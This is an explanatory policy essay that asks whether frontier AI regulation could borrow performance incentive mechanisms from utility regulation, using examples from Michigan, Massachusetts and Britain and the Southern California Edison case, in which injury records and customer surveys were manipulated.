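# Adding safety incentives to AI regulation, or replacing the regulation

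## What is an incentive add-on, and what would it be added to?

An incentive add-on is a reward or penalty that depends on measured results and is added to regulation that stays in force. Utility regulators, the public bodies that oversee electricity and gas companies, have long used these add-ons, which they call performance incentive mechanisms. Each has a metric (such as the minutes customers spend without power), a target, and a sum of money that the company gains for beating the target or loses for missing it. A government could in principle do something similar with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, by paying them for safer results without changing their legal duties. The alternatives are to leave the present rules alone or to replace them.

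Suppose the law requires a gas company to get a crew to any reported leak within an hour. This duty is the company's baseline obligation, which applies whether or not anyone pays for good performance. A legislature that wants faster crews could keep the rule and add a bonus for every year in which the average arrival time is below forty minutes. The bonus would be an incentive add-on, and the company would still break the law if a crew took 61 minutes. The legislature could instead repeal the rule and write a different one, perhaps with a new agency to run it, which would be a regime replacement. The distinction depends on whether the change removes an existing duty, so even a short bill that removes one replaces something, and a bonus scheme that removes none is an add-on however expensive it is.

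Unlike a replacement, an incentive add-on leaves existing legal requirements in place. Colorado replaced the broad AI Act it passed in 2024 before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the governor signed a notice-based substitute on 14 May 2026, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

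### How regulators set a utility's prices

Under cost-of-service regulation, the traditional American system, a utility does not choose its own prices. It files a rate case, in which the regulator examines its costs over a test year and sets prices to cover them plus a return on invested capital. Allowed revenue is roughly R = C + rB, where C is operating cost, B is the value of the company's plant and equipment (the rate base) and r is the permitted rate of return. *Utility Performance Incentive Mechanisms* (Whited, Woolf and Napoleon, 2015), a handbook the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics prepared for the Western Interstate Energy Board, describes the incentives this creates. If r exceeds the company's cost of borrowing, building things is profitable in itself. For example, if r were 10% and the company borrowed at 6%, a $100 million substation would earn $4 million a year more than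 it cost to finance. Regulators can refuse to pass on imprudent spending, but they rarely do. Selling more power between rate cases usually raises profits too, which gives the company a reason to resist energy efficiency. And because it can expect to recover the cost of conventional projects, it has little reason to avoid risky ones or to try anything new.

Performance-based regulation ties a company's prices less closely to its costs. The regulator fixes prices or revenue for several years, often about five, and the company keeps what it saves. Many states adopted the British formula RPI − X, which lets prices rise each year by the increase in the retail price index minus a productivity factor X. If inflation is 3% and X is 1%, the cap rises by 2%, and a company whose costs grow more slowly than that keeps the difference until the next review. One easy way to cut costs is to let the service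 get worse, so regulators usually attach performance incentives to the parts of the service they want to protect.

Most regulators have added pieces of performance-based regulation to the regime they already had, though much of the literature treats the two regimes as rivals. The economist Joskow, in a review of American electricity regulation, calls the choice between them "a false dichotomy". No American regulator of electricity distribution relies on a simple price cap alone. Regulators typically review prices every three to five years, and they go back to cost-of-service methods to set the new starting prices. This mixing also explains why counts of the states that have "adopted" performance-based regulation vary so much. One report that Joskow cites found at least one such mechanism in 39 states, but only a handful have a comprehensive scheme like Britain's.

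Whited and colleagues write that performance incentives "can be used in any regulatory context" and that a regulator can introduce them in steps at relatively low risk. The regulator first chooses an area of performance and requires the company to report a metric. It can then set a target, and it attaches money to the target only at the end. If the metric proves useless at the reporting stage, the regulator has lost little more than staff time.

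The "contexts" in the handbook are cost-of-service regulation, performance-based regulation and a set of newer utility models then under discussion. In all of them the regulator controls prices or revenue, so the handbook is evidence that incentives fit many kinds of utility regulation, but it isn't evidence either way about an industry whose prices are unregulated. The handbook calls incentives "low risk", but it also warns of rewards out of proportion to the benefit, managers who neglect whatever carries no bonus, and companies that game the numbers. Most of these dangers arise at the last step, when money is attached. Joskow gives another reason for some caution about this type of guidance. He looked at perhaps 100 regulatory orders, reports and advisory documents and found that they rarely if ever discuss the central problems of incentive theory, such as what a regulator should do when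 the company knows far more than the regulator does.

The handbook's advice to examine existing incentives before adding new ones applies easily to AI, though. Whited and colleagues quote Peter Bradford's remark that "all ratemaking is incentive ratemaking." Any set of rules rewards some conduct and deters other conduct, whether or not its drafters intended it. A regulator of AI developers should therefore first work out which incentives current law creates.

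### What binds frontier developers now

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have heavier duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk. This presumption starts at 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train the model (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers must test these models (including with simulated attacks), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to mitigate risks comes closest to requiring a result, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain.

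In the United States, the binding duties come from the states, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for them. It requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to "write, implement, and comply with" a published safety framework, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The framework sets out how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports go to the public, while similar disclosures under the EU's AI Act go to regulators. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency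 Law for Frontier Models*.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same plan, so closely that MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds their definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical to California's. New York also makes large developers register with the state and, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains, send in recurring summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main differences in timing and oversight, drawn from MultiState, National Law Review, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), are these:

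| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | From 1 January 2028 |
| Main state body | Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

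A developer is unlikely to run a different safety programme for each state, so the strictest common version of the state rules may well become the national one, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally binding, and Tam's *United States* lists it among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration prefers to legislation.

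These instruments prescribe procedures, such as writing and following a plan, publishing, reporting, and letting an auditor in. None of them sets a level of harm or risk that the developer must not exceed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described a draft of SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the safety plans. Illinois's audit goes further than anything in the other two states, but an audit can only be as demanding as the document it checks against. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this point about a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026, in which a similar audit would test whether a lab complies with the framework it wrote for itself.

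AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a respectable case for procedure. It argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. California's government seems less content with that approach than it was. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations, which are not law, that the state should set baseline standards instead of leaving this to the companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and give itself the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also confirms that he has signed SB 813, which sets up private bodies to assess AI systems for safety.

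A law that holds a developer to its own framework gives it a reason to write a modest one, since each added promise is another it could break. It's hard to say how strong this incentive is, because concern for reputation and fear of stricter laws push the other way. The penalties are not large either. For a company just over California's $500 million revenue line, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The state laws also offer no reward for doing better than the minimum. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* observes that Illinois encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but the state does not require them. An add-on would offer developers a financial reward for doing better than the minimum.

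### Whether the state laws will last

An add-on needs a stable baseline, and in the United States the state laws that would provide one might not last. Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law on the same subject, would be a regime replacement for any state duty it displaced. Attempts at pre-emption have not yet produced a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Executive Order 14365, issued that December, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states whose laws the administration considers "onerous" from some federal broadband money. In 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework, and the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which conflicting state laws would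 give way. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some state laws may yet face a challenge under the executive order.

The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create national duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Its original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would replace this clause with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective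 than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full revised text is not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Anthropic has also shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) predicts that it would override some state rules too.

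The argument over pre-emption is mostly about cost and speed. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden small firms most and may drive some services out of some states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year bar on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". For an add-on, the exact wording of the pre-emption clause would matter more than either point. An optional reward for developers would arguably impose no "obligation", so even the original FRONTIER clause might allow a state to offer one. A state penalty for missing a safety target would be much more likely to be pre-empted, at least if the target rested on audits or incident reports.

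### A utility is a monopoly with regulated prices

The largest difference between the two industries is who sets prices. A distribution utility is a monopoly, and the regulator sets what its customers pay. The regulator can easily tie the utility's revenue to its performance by adding a term to the formula, so that allowed revenue becomes R = C + rB + I, where I is positive in a good year and negative in a bad one, and customers' bills make up the difference. An AI developer sets its own prices, and its customers can go to a rival. A government has no R to add to, so the money for a reward would have to come from elsewhere, or the reward would have to take a form other than money.

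Without a price control, it is also harder to decide how large an AI developer's reward should be. A utility regulator sees the company's costs in every rate case and knows roughly what profit it has permitted. If the rate base is $1 billion and the return is 10%, a $5 million incentive changes the year's $100 million return by a twentieth, enough for managers to notice. Nobody has comparable figures for what a given safety measure costs an AI developer. The developer's profits have no regulated ceiling and, unlike a distribution utility's, may depend on releasing a model before a competitor does. A bonus that would matter a great deal to a utility could therefore be trivial compared with the gain from an earlier launch.

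Having few frontier AI labs doesn't remove this difficulty. Khan counts roughly five, but even if there were only one, the difficulty would remain until a government also controlled its prices, which none of the laws above does. The steps of the utility method that come before the money do carry over. A regulator can choose a metric, require companies to report it and publish a target without controlling prices. California already collects incident reports, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. These reports are a rough beginning of such a record.

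## How do utility regulators turn performance into money?

Whited and colleagues advise utility regulators to first state their policy goal and work out which incentives the existing rules create. The regulator then chooses a metric, sets a target and attaches money to it. Once the scheme is running, the regulator reviews and corrects it.

Michigan took almost three years to complete these steps, even though outage records at one of the two utilities went back to at least 2012. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Order* (2025), the commission set up a working group on electricity outages in April 2023, published a first proposal that August and had received nearly 300 comments by early December. It adopted a scheme in February 2025, and 2026 was the first year with money at stake.

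### Choosing what to measure

An incentive scheme can fail if its goals are vague. Nevada's regulator could grant "critical facility" status to power projects that protected reliability, diversified the state's energy sources or developed renewable energy. Projects with this status might earn a higher return, but the rules never defined how to judge them against these aims. By 2010, every request the regulator had approved was for a gas-fired plant, and the state had begun to worry about relying too heavily on gas.

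Existing incentives sometimes make a payment unnecessary. In 2004, California's commission asked why a utility should need a bonus for "what it is already funded and expected to do", since ordinary rates already covered the cost of safe and reliable service. It required anyone who proposed an incentive to prove that it was necessary and cost-effective.

Whited and colleagues give six criteria for a metric. It should track the policy goal, have a clear definition, use reasonably available data, be objective and largely free of outside influences, be easy to interpret, and be easy to verify.

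The first criterion rules out many convenient numbers. If the goal is to reduce demand at peak hours, the number of customers who join a programme is a poor metric, because they may join without changing how they use electricity. *Looking Under the Hood*, by the American energy research organisation RMI, gives figures for both enrolment and peak-hour charging at Con Edison in New York. In 2024 the utility enrolled more than 20,000 drivers in a programme that manages when electric cars charge, 65% more than at the end of 2023. Charging at peak hours fell by 11%, which is a much closer measure of what the regulator wanted. RMI credits an earnings incentive for these results, but neither figure separates the effect of the incentive from that of the programme it paid for.

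A utility's measured reliability depends on which outages are counted. A common measure, the system average interruption duration index (SAIDI), adds up the minutes that every customer spent without power and divides by the number of customers. Suppose a utility has 100,000 customers and a fault cuts off 20,000 of them for 90 minutes. That is 1.8 million customer-minutes, which adds 18 minutes to the year's SAIDI. The same fault adds nothing if a major storm caused it and the regulator excludes major storms. In Maryland, investor-owned utilities excluded planned outages while cooperatives included them, so their figures were not comparable.

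Some obvious measures of performance are unsuitable because outside influences affect them. A customer's average bill, for example, is a poor test of a utility's efficiency because it also moves with fuel prices, the weather and the economy. Opinion surveys can be objective enough if the questions are specific. Massachusetts replaced a general question about satisfaction with narrower ones, such as whether the utility had solved the customer's problem at the first contact. Verifying the data becomes more important once money depends on it. California eventually made Southern California Edison refund rewards that it had earned on manipulated data.

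### Setting a target

In theory, the best target is the point at which a further improvement costs as much as it is worth to customers. Norway's regulators build this into a utility's revenue, using surveys to estimate what customers would pay to avoid outages. They raise the utility's revenue for the following year if outages fall below a baseline and cut it if outages rise above it. A profit-maximizing utility will keep spending on reliability until the next improvement costs more than customers think it is worth.

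These values are hard to estimate for many kinds of performance, but even a rough estimate helps. A 2010 survey in Ontario found that 89% of residential customers were satisfied with the reliability of their supply and that more than half would not pay for better reliability. Under a demanding reliability target, most customers would have paid for an improvement they did not want.

Regulators can base a target on the company's own record, on results at similar companies, on statistical models of the most efficient firms, or on an engineering study of the company itself. The company's own record is the easiest to obtain, but using it gives the company a reason to hold back, because a good year leads to a harder target next time (economists call this the ratchet effect). A company that expects its first target soon can also gain from a bad year beforehand.

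Comparison with other companies can also go wrong. In 1988 California agreed to pay Pacific Gas and Electric for the output of its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The deal became profitable above a certain capacity factor (the share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces), and this threshold was based on industry averages. Similar plants averaged 58%, but Diablo Canyon's two reactors had already been running at about 68% and 77%, so the company could profit without improving.

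Michigan's utilities and their critics disagreed more about the target than about the metric. The commission's staff proposed to calculate the baseline for outages in ordinary weather from the best two of the latest three years. Consumers Energy, one of the two large utilities, objected that this would have put it in the penalty range in each of the previous six years, and asked for a five-year baseline. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, thought the proposal too lenient. It wanted to count outages in all weather, and calculated that the two utilities could average 615 and 635 minutes a year without a penalty and still rank among the worst in the country. The two complaints were partly about different numbers, but both may have been fair, because a target can be beyond what a company has ever managed and still be well below what its customers could expect elsewhere.

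If a regulator counts only the current year's result, a company may put off maintenance or take risks with safety to improve it. A three-year rolling average gives the company more reason to make repairs that last.

Regulators often surround the target with a deadband, a range in which no money changes hands. It usually extends about one standard deviation of past results (a measure of how much results typically vary from year to year) on each side of the target. A deadband reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. If a company's underlying performance is exactly on target and its yearly results follow a bell curve around it, a deadband of one standard deviation would still leave it with a reward or penalty in about 32% of years by chance alone. With half a standard deviation, the figure is about 62%.

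A deadband can also tempt a company to let its performance slip to the bottom of the range, where there is still no penalty. If the regulator then recalculates the target from recent results, the range moves down and the company can slip again. Whited and colleagues suggest narrowing the deadband over time or no longer basing the target on past performance.

This step would be hard to copy for AI. A regulator needs several years of comparable results to know how much of the variation is due to chance. California has required developers to report safety incidents only since January 2026, and a developer's models may change so much in a year that earlier results don't predict later ones well.

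### Three ways to calculate the payment

Once there is a target, the regulator needs a formula that turns the result into a sum of money. Whited and colleagues compare three. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the result beats the target, so that z = (result − target) / standard deviation, and let M be the maximum payment. For results above the target, the formulas are:

- Linear: payment = 0.5 × z × M, up to the maximum at z = 2.
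- Quadratic: payment = 0.25 × z² × M, also up to the maximum at z = 2.
- Step: nothing below z = 0.5, half of M from there until z = 1.5, and all of M from z = 1.5 upwards.

Penalties mirror the rewards. Squaring a negative number makes it positive, so the quadratic rule needs a separate provision that a result below the target brings a penalty.

In the handbook's example the target is 1.0, the result is 1.75, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the maximum is $5 million. This gives z = (1.75 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 1.5. The linear rule pays 0.5 × 1.5 × $5 million = $3,750,000. The quadratic rule pays 0.25 × 2.25 × $5 million = $2,812,500. Under the step rule, 1.5 is exactly the point at which the payment rises to the full $5 million. Other results compare as follows:

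| Standard deviations above target | Linear | Quadratic | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $1,250,000 | $312,500 | $2,500,000 |
| 1.0 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 1.5 | $3,750,000 | $2,812,500 | $5,000,000 |
| 2.0 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

The linear rule is easy to understand, and each improvement is worth the same amount until the company reaches the maximum. The quadratic rule pays little near the target, somewhat like a deadband, but each further improvement is worth more than the last. Massachusetts has used a version of the quadratic rule since 2001. Its regulator thought this tied the consequences more closely to a company's failure to meet its service standards. But the quadratic rule gives a company close to its target little reason to do better.

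Step rules are common because they are simple to run, but they can make a large payment depend on a very small difference in score. If the company in the example had scored 1.74 instead of 1.75, the linear payment would have fallen by $50,000, the quadratic payment by $74,500 and the step payment by $2.5 million. Under the step rule, the company could therefore justify spending up to $2.5 million to gain that last hundredth, whether on repairs or on lawyers who argue that one outage should not count. Late in the year, a manager just short of the threshold might also send crews out in dangerous weather or postpone an inspection that would interrupt service. Whited and colleagues warn of both long disputes over the evaluation and unsafe practices. These risks apply to penalties as much as to rewards.

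### Rewards, penalties and who pays

Many schemes are symmetrical, with equal rewards and penalties for beating or missing the target by the same amount. A penalty alone may make more sense where the service is essential or where customers gain little from anything above the target. Alberta's regulator refused in 2012 to reward utilities for exceeding service standards. It argued that a company in a competitive market may lose customers if it raises its quality and its price, but a monopoly's customers have to pay for the extra quality even if they don't want it.

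Rewards alone suit goals such as energy efficiency, where customers benefit from every additional saving that costs less than it is worth. New York abolished the penalties in its efficiency scheme in 2012 because the threat of them had made utilities cautious and target-setting contentious. The regime Britain began in 2015 used penalties alone for complaints, which could lose a distribution company up to 0.5% of its annual base revenue, and rewards alone for connecting small customers quickly, which could earn it up to 0.4%.

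RMI, which keeps a database of American schemes, finds that utilities generally avoid penalties. It concludes that penalty-only schemes may be a powerful tool that regulators use too little. But utilities would also avoid penalties if they had negotiated easy targets. To tell whether the penalties worked, one would need to know whether performance improved after they were introduced.

American penalties may also face a legal obstacle. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the securities regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud. The city of Ann Arbor raised the ruling with Michigan's commission and thought it might extend to other regulators. The risk looks small for a state commission, because the Court has never applied the constitutional right to a civil jury to the states, but a federal agency that wanted to fine AI developers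 for missing a target would have to take it seriously.

Customers pay for both the reward and any new equipment that the improvement required, so Whited and colleagues advise that rewards should not exceed the net benefit to customers. One way to ensure this is a shared-savings scheme, in which the company keeps a fixed share of the money it saves and customers get the rest.

It is less obvious who should receive the money from a penalty. In Michigan, an association of business customers wanted it returned to the customers affected, and the Citizens Utility Board wanted direct payments to people who had lost power. Consumers Energy, a utility, wanted to keep the money and spend it on its network. This would mean fewer outages but a weaker penalty, since the company would lose only the freedom to spend the money elsewhere.

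Michigan's utilities also disputed how the rewards should relate to their existing duties. The staff proposal allowed a net reward only to a utility that met the state's existing service standards. Ann Arbor wanted a stricter version, in which a utility that failed any of those standards also could not use a good result on one metric to cancel a penalty on another. Consumers Energy replied that the standards also cover things like meter reading and gas service, which are unrelated to power cuts.

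### How large the payment should be

A reward or penalty has to be large enough for managers to notice but still in proportion to the benefit. Regulators often express it in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of return on equity, which is a company's profit as a percentage of its shareholders' money. In an example from Whited and colleagues, $2.5 million equals 25 basis points for a utility, which implies shareholders' equity of about $1 billion, ignoring tax. A full reward would raise a 10% return to 10.25%. The $2.5 million is also 0.9% of the utility's transmission and distribution revenue and 3.1% of its pre-tax earnings.

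Basis points are useful for judging the size of an incentive, but Whited and colleagues recommend fixing the payment in dollars. If the reward is set at 25 basis points and the company's equity grows from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, the reward grows from $2.5 million to $3 million with no improvement in performance. This strengthens the incentive utilities already have to build too much. Not all regulators have followed the advice. Illinois assigned basis points to each of Commonwealth Edison's metrics, according to NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators. RMI found that between 2020 and 2023 the highest average rewards came from schemes based on return on equity and from shared savings.

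In the United States, a utility's incentives have often been capped at a combined 1% to 3% of base revenue (Whited 2015, *Performance Incentive Mechanisms*). Britain allowed much larger incentives. The handbook cites modelling by Ofgem, the energy regulator, which suggested that performance incentives could raise or lower a company's return on equity by about 3 percentage points from an allowed return of 6%. For a company with $1 billion of equity, this would be about $30 million a year, twelve times the sum in the handbook's example. Whited's slides, written two months after the handbook, give 5 percentage points, but the lower figure is probably safer because it comes from Ofgem's own calculations. After including what companies could make by cutting costs, Ofgem expected returns to range from about 2% to more than 10%, and it intended the worst performers to earn less than the cost of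 their debt.

Michigan's sums are much smaller. The commission limited rewards and penalties to a total of $10 million for 2026, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC establishes financial incentives, penalties for electric utilities to improve reliability performance* (2025). This amount is split across seven metrics, including the average length of outages, the speed of repairs after storms and the number of customers with four or more outages a year. Planet Detroit (2026) reports that DTE, one of the state's two large utilities, had operating earnings of $1.53 billion in 2025. Even if DTE had to pay the whole $10 million, that would be about 0.65% of those earnings. When the scheme was announced, a ratepayer group told Planet Detroit that the sums were too small. Consumers Energy, the other large utility, had asked for a limit of $5 million.

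Regulators still have good reason to start small. A small payment limits the damage if the formula is wrong, and some companies may respond to it anyway because they dislike failing publicly. Whited and colleagues recommend starting this way and raising the amount only if necessary. They also think it would take incentives much larger than the American ones to draw utilities away from profiting through construction. A regulator that gets a weak response to a small payment therefore shouldn't conclude that incentives don't work, because the payment may have been too small.

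Regulators usually guard against paying too much by capping the total, but one cap may not seem enough. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' own staff had asked for a second cap on performance bonuses in a case that the commission's *Final Order* (2025) closed.

### What the company can control

Rewards should depend on things the company can influence. Otherwise the incentive has no effect on its behaviour, and customers pay the company for luck. At the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, which Southern California Edison partly owned, an incentive scheme broke this rule even though its metric was sound.

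The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 01-09-041* (2001) describes a scheme that rewarded Edison for any reactor that ran above a capacity factor of 80% over a fuel cycle. The scheme had no penalties. For each extra kilowatt-hour, the company received half the difference between the price of replacement power and the cost of the nuclear fuel. When the parties negotiated this in the 1990s, they expected replacement power to cost three to five cents per kilowatt-hour. But the California energy crisis raised prices, and The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, told the commission that they had been about ten times higher since June 2000.

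If fuel cost half a cent per kilowatt-hour, a replacement price of 4 cents would earn Edison half of the 3.5-cent difference, or 1.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a replacement price of 40 cents, the same performance would earn 19.75 cents, more than eleven times as much. Edison could influence the capacity factor but not the replacement price. In September 2001 the commission, with Edison's agreement, capped the replacement price at 5 cents, which would limit the reward to 2.25 cents at the same assumed fuel cost.

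A fixed price would not have solved the problem. Diablo Canyon's agreement had one, which rose only with inflation, and by the mid-1990s the plant was earning more than 12 cents per kilowatt-hour while wholesale power in the region cost about 3 cents. In either case, a cap or a shared-savings rule limits what customers lose when the forecast is wrong. A bonus set as a percentage of an AI developer's revenue would have Palo Verde's defect, since sales can double for reasons unrelated to safety.

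Few results are entirely within a company's control, but regulators can still use some that it only partly controls. A utility can't prevent a storm, but it can trim trees and have crews ready beforehand, so Michigan's scheme measures how quickly power returns after a storm. Consumers Energy accepted a 90% target for restoring power within 48 hours of a catastrophic storm, but asked for a deadband from 87.5% to 92.5% because damage from the largest storms takes longer to repair.

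### Changing a scheme once it is running

Regulators sometimes have to correct their schemes, but frequent changes make companies reluctant to invest in improvements that take years to pay off. The Palo Verde cap came more than a year after prices rose. Michigan scheduled its first review to begin by 15 October 2027, so that the utilities know how long the current metrics will last.

Several states have extended their schemes to new goals. In March 2026, Minnesota added metrics to its energy-efficiency incentive, including spending on low-income households and savings from insulation (Center for Energy and Environment, *PUC approves new metrics for utility ECO financial incentive*, 2026). The Hawaii Public Utilities Commission (2025) claims that Hawaii uses more elements of performance-based regulation than any other state.

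Michigan is also considering extending its outage scheme. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Commission seeks comment on proposal tying earnings penalties to outcomes* (2026) describes a second phase that could cover connecting solar panels and electric vehicles to the grid, access to customer data and the use of smart meters. The association of business customers had urged the commission to learn from the outage scheme before adding to it, but the proposal came out in August 2026, before the scheme had completed its first year.

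## What happened when utilities were paid for their safety record?

From 1997 to 2003, California offered Southern California Edison a reward for keeping workplace injuries low. The number Edison reported fell by 69% between 1997 and 2002, but nobody can say how much of the decline was real, because the records were unreliable. Injuries are easier to hide than power cuts, which customers notice, because sometimes only the employee and a supervisor know about them. In New York, by contrast, gas companies lose money when they miss safety targets.

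### How Edison counted injuries

According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008), Edison's benchmark was 13.0 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked (roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees). Edison could earn a reward for a rate below 12.7 and faced a penalty for a rate above 13.3, with neither in the deadband between them. California's workplace safety rules stayed in force, so the incentive was an add-on to regulation.

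The count combined recordable injuries and first aid cases. Recordable injuries are those that state law requires an employer to log, including any that need medical treatment beyond first aid. First aid cases are minor, such as a small cut that needs only a bandage. Edison had no legal duty to track first aid cases before the scheme began, but the scheme included them because a larger total was supposed to give steadier figures.

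Edison kept its own count of injuries. It had never had a system for recording every first aid case, and it didn't set one up when the number began to affect its reward. The manager who developed the incentive later testified that he hadn't clearly understood what first aid meant. The commission thought this a poor excuse, since the state's regulations list all fourteen treatments that count as first aid. Edison's internal auditors examined its injury records in 1998, 1999 and 2001, but they didn't know that first aid cases affected the reward.

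These are the figures that Edison filed:

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First aid cases | 511 | 320 | 227 | 174 | 96 | 72 |
| Recordable injuries and illnesses | 702 | 684 | 586 | 457 | 413 | 299 |
| Total | 1,213 | 1,004 | 813 | 631 | 509 | 371 |

Minor injuries normally far outnumber serious ones, but Edison reported more serious injuries than minor ones every year. The commission's enforcement staff cited Heinrich's triangle, a rule of thumb that for every 300 minor injuries there are 29 serious ones and one very serious or fatal one. By that rule, Edison's 702 recordable injuries in 1997 would imply about 7,000 first aid cases. Even if the rule overstates the ratio tenfold, Edison should have had about 700, but it reported 511. In 2002 a single facility, Mohave, had 185 first aid cases that were missing from the company's total of 72.

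Some recordable injuries were also left out of the company's records. Some employees treated themselves or saw their own doctor instead of the company's, and some took sick leave or vacation for the days they lost. Supervisors sometimes advised or allowed this. In other cases the company knew about the injury but misfiled it. A 1999 audit found that Edison had left more than 100 recordable injuries out of its log for 1998. The company had reported an 8% fall for that year, but the true figure was a rise of at least 4%. At the San Onofre nuclear plant, the safety group misclassified injuries for five years, although the company's auditors and lawyers knew the classifications were disputed.

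Edison's investigators traced much of the under-reporting to staff bonuses. The regulator's reward went to the company, but Edison also paid staff through its own bonus plan, Results Sharing, which depended partly on injury figures. The maximum bonus for a unionised employee rose from $400 a year to about $3,600 by 1999. Some safety bonuses went to whole groups, so a worker who reported a sprained wrist could cost colleagues money. Others grew with each period without an injury, so workers had more to lose by reporting one as time went on. Supervisors whose teams had many recordable injuries risked a bad evaluation or lower pay.

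It's hard to say how much of this the regulator's money caused. Results Sharing began in 1995, two years before the scheme, and Edison's first aid records had been incomplete since at least 1987, so some injuries would have gone unreported anyway. But the union at San Onofre testified that managers there changed how they recorded injuries soon after the scheme started, and that they intimidated and disciplined employees who reported them. The union had contract disputes with the company at the time, so its testimony calls for some caution. Edison did not deny the events but disputed that they had much effect on the figures. At the very least, rewards of $5 million a year gave senior managers little reason to question a falling count.

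### How a false count becomes a target

The commission set the original benchmark from Edison's records for 1987 to 1993. It lowered the benchmark to 9.8 for 2002 and to 8.6 for 2003, each time using the latest seven years of data. These included years when Edison had under-reported.

Suppose a company's true rate is 12 and it starts to report 5. Each year has a weight of one seventh in the benchmark, so the first false year lowers the next benchmark by (12 − 5) / 7 = 1. Through this ratchet effect, each false year increases the penalty for going back to honest reporting. After seven false years the benchmark is 5. If a new manager then reports the true rate of 12, the company is far into the penalty range, although its workplaces are no more dangerous than before.

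The original benchmark had a similar problem. Because Edison's records for 1987 to 1993 missed many first aid cases, the benchmark of 13.0 was lower than the true historical rate. If the company had started to count properly in 1997, its rate would probably have jumped, and it might have paid a penalty for keeping better records. Edison therefore argued that the metric was flawed from the start and should produce neither rewards nor penalties. The commission replied that Edison had agreed to the metric and had proposed no changes at a review in 1999. Both arguments had merit, since the metric was badly designed and Edison had kept claiming the money. A few years of reporting without payments, as the Synapse handbook recommends, might have exposed the problem before any money was at stake.

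### How the falsification came to light

Under the same scheme, the commission also paid Edison up to $10 million a year for good customer satisfaction scores. In March 2003 an Edison executive received an anonymous letter alleging that planners, the employees who design customers' electrical connections, were manipulating the survey used to produce those scores.

An independent company, Maritz Research, carried out the survey, but this did little good because Edison supplied the telephone numbers and its employees could choose who was surveyed. A planner who expected a complaint could leave the number blank, scramble its digits or enter a relative's number instead. Meter readers could influence the sample more easily, because the survey covered only customers they had selected by pressing a button on a hand-held device.

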